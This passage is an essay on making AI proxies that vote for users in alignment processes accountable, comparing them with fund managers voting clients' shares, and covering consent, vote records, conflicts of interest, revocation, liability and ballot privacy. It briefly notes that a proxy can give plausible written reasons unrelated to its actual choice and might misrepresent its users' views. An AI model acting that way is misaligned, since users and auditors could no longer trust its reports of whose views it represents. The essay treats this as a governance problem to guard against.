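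Fund investing is a relatively safe place to try AI representatives because a manager with legal duties is already responsible for each vote. The manager could compare the AI's predictions with the votes of people who had chosen for themselves, and stop using the system if the predictions were poor. But those people may not be typical. A model that learned mainly from the 2% of investors who had enrolled could misjudge the other 98%, few of whom would be paying enough attention to complain.

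An investor would need to be able to see a predicted vote before the deadline, change it, correct the preferences behind it, and switch the representative off. If the representative also predicts how the investor would vote with more knowledge, the investor should be able to see when that prediction differs from the ordinary one and choose which counts. Otherwise the fund could present its own opinion as what the investor would think if better informed.

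### What would make an AI proxy accountable

Shareholder voting suggests five requirements for an accountable delegated vote. The law meets them only partly, and an alignment process would probably have no specific law to rely on.

| Requirement | A manager voting clients' shares | An AI proxy in an alignment process |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The client agrees to the scope of the manager's authority after full disclosure | The user might accept it in an assistant's general terms without noticing |
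| A record of votes and reasons | The manager keeps records, and mutual funds publish votes but not reasons | The provider may keep no record, or keep one that only it can see |
| Loyalty | The manager must act in the client's interest and disclose conflicts | The provider may also develop the model that the votes will shape |
| A way to revoke | The client can change the arrangement for future votes | Revoking it after training may leave the vote's effect in the model |
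| Someone liable | The manager answers to the SEC | The provider, the organiser and the user could each blame another |

The SEC's disclosure standard would be a good starting point for authorization: disclosure should be specific enough for the client to understand the facts and make an informed decision. "Your assistant may take part in surveys for you" would not meet that standard. A better request would name the developer, the subjects and the effect of the votes. The consent would expire after, say, six months, because consent without an end date has the same weakness as a standing instruction to follow the board.

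A proxy's written reasons are of limited use, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. The record should identify the model and the user's instructions, and preserve the exact text the proxy read and the user's stored preferences at the time. An investigator could then rerun the vote with one detail changed. If removing a claim about a proposal's supporters reversed the vote, the claim probably mattered, even if the proxy gave a different reason.

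Loyalty is the hardest requirement to meet by disclosure alone. A pension fund can hire lawyers or move its money if it learns that its manager has a conflict of interest. But a user who learns that their assistant's provider would benefit from a vote can do little except switch the proxy off, and most users would be too busy to judge how serious the conflict was. The organiser could instead bar a provider's proxies from voting on principles for that provider's own models. That would exclude many of those models' heaviest users, unless they voted directly or through another company's proxy.

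The deadline for revoking a vote should allow for inattentive users. Few people on Habermolt corrected their agents, so a short review period would leave most votes as the agents cast them. A developer could wait a month before training on the votes and remind users about those on which their agent was unsure. It could also store the votes separately from other training data, so that it can exclude revoked ones the next time it trains a reward model.

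It is hard to determine what the liable party would owe, because one user's mistaken vote causes no measurable loss, even if the same fault affects 100,000 users and changes a rule. A duty to repair the result would therefore achieve more than compensation. If a provider discovered that an update had made its proxies misread a question, it should have to tell the organiser and the users, and the organiser should have to recount or repeat the vote. Consumer protection and contract law may help in some cases, particularly if a company made false claims about its proxy. But the organiser can act without waiting for a court by accepting votes only from providers that agree to these conditions and excluding those that break them.

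Users should not carry most of this responsibility. They choose a proxy and can give it bad instructions, but they can't inspect the model or see what it did for everyone else. Managers are professionals who charge for their judgement, which is part of why they are still legally bound by their duties when they rely on advice.

### Public records of private opinions

Researchers could study robo-voting because funds' votes were published, and those votes reveal little about any one investor. But a personal proxy's vote is supposed to express its user's own opinion. A public list of names and votes could show an employer or a government what someone thinks about religion, drugs or surveillance. People who feared this might tell their proxies less, and the proxies would then use the default.

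Even with the names removed, someone who already knew a few of a user's opinions might be able to pick out that user's record and read their other votes. Twenty yes-or-no votes have more than a million possible combinations, so in a group of 1,000 people many records could be unique.

An organiser could instead publish totals for each question, broken down by provider and model version, and leave out categories with few users. The totals could show that 80% of one model's proxies opposed a principle that only 50% of another's opposed. They would not show whether the first model misrepresented its users or attracted people with different views. To find that out, an auditor would need individual proxies' votes and the answers of users who voted without a proxy. The organiser could give a few independent auditors access to this data under a duty of confidentiality, and publish their findings.

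Each user should have access to their own full record, but proof of how someone voted lets a buyer pay for the vote or an employer demand it, which secret ballots exist partly to prevent. Letting users change their votes privately until the deadline would make early proof less valuable, since the buyer couldn't know whether the vote had changed afterwards. The final record would still be proof once voting had closed, so the organiser might show it only on a screen and provide no signed copy. A determined buyer could ask to watch the screen, but buying thousands of votes that way would be slow and hard to hide.
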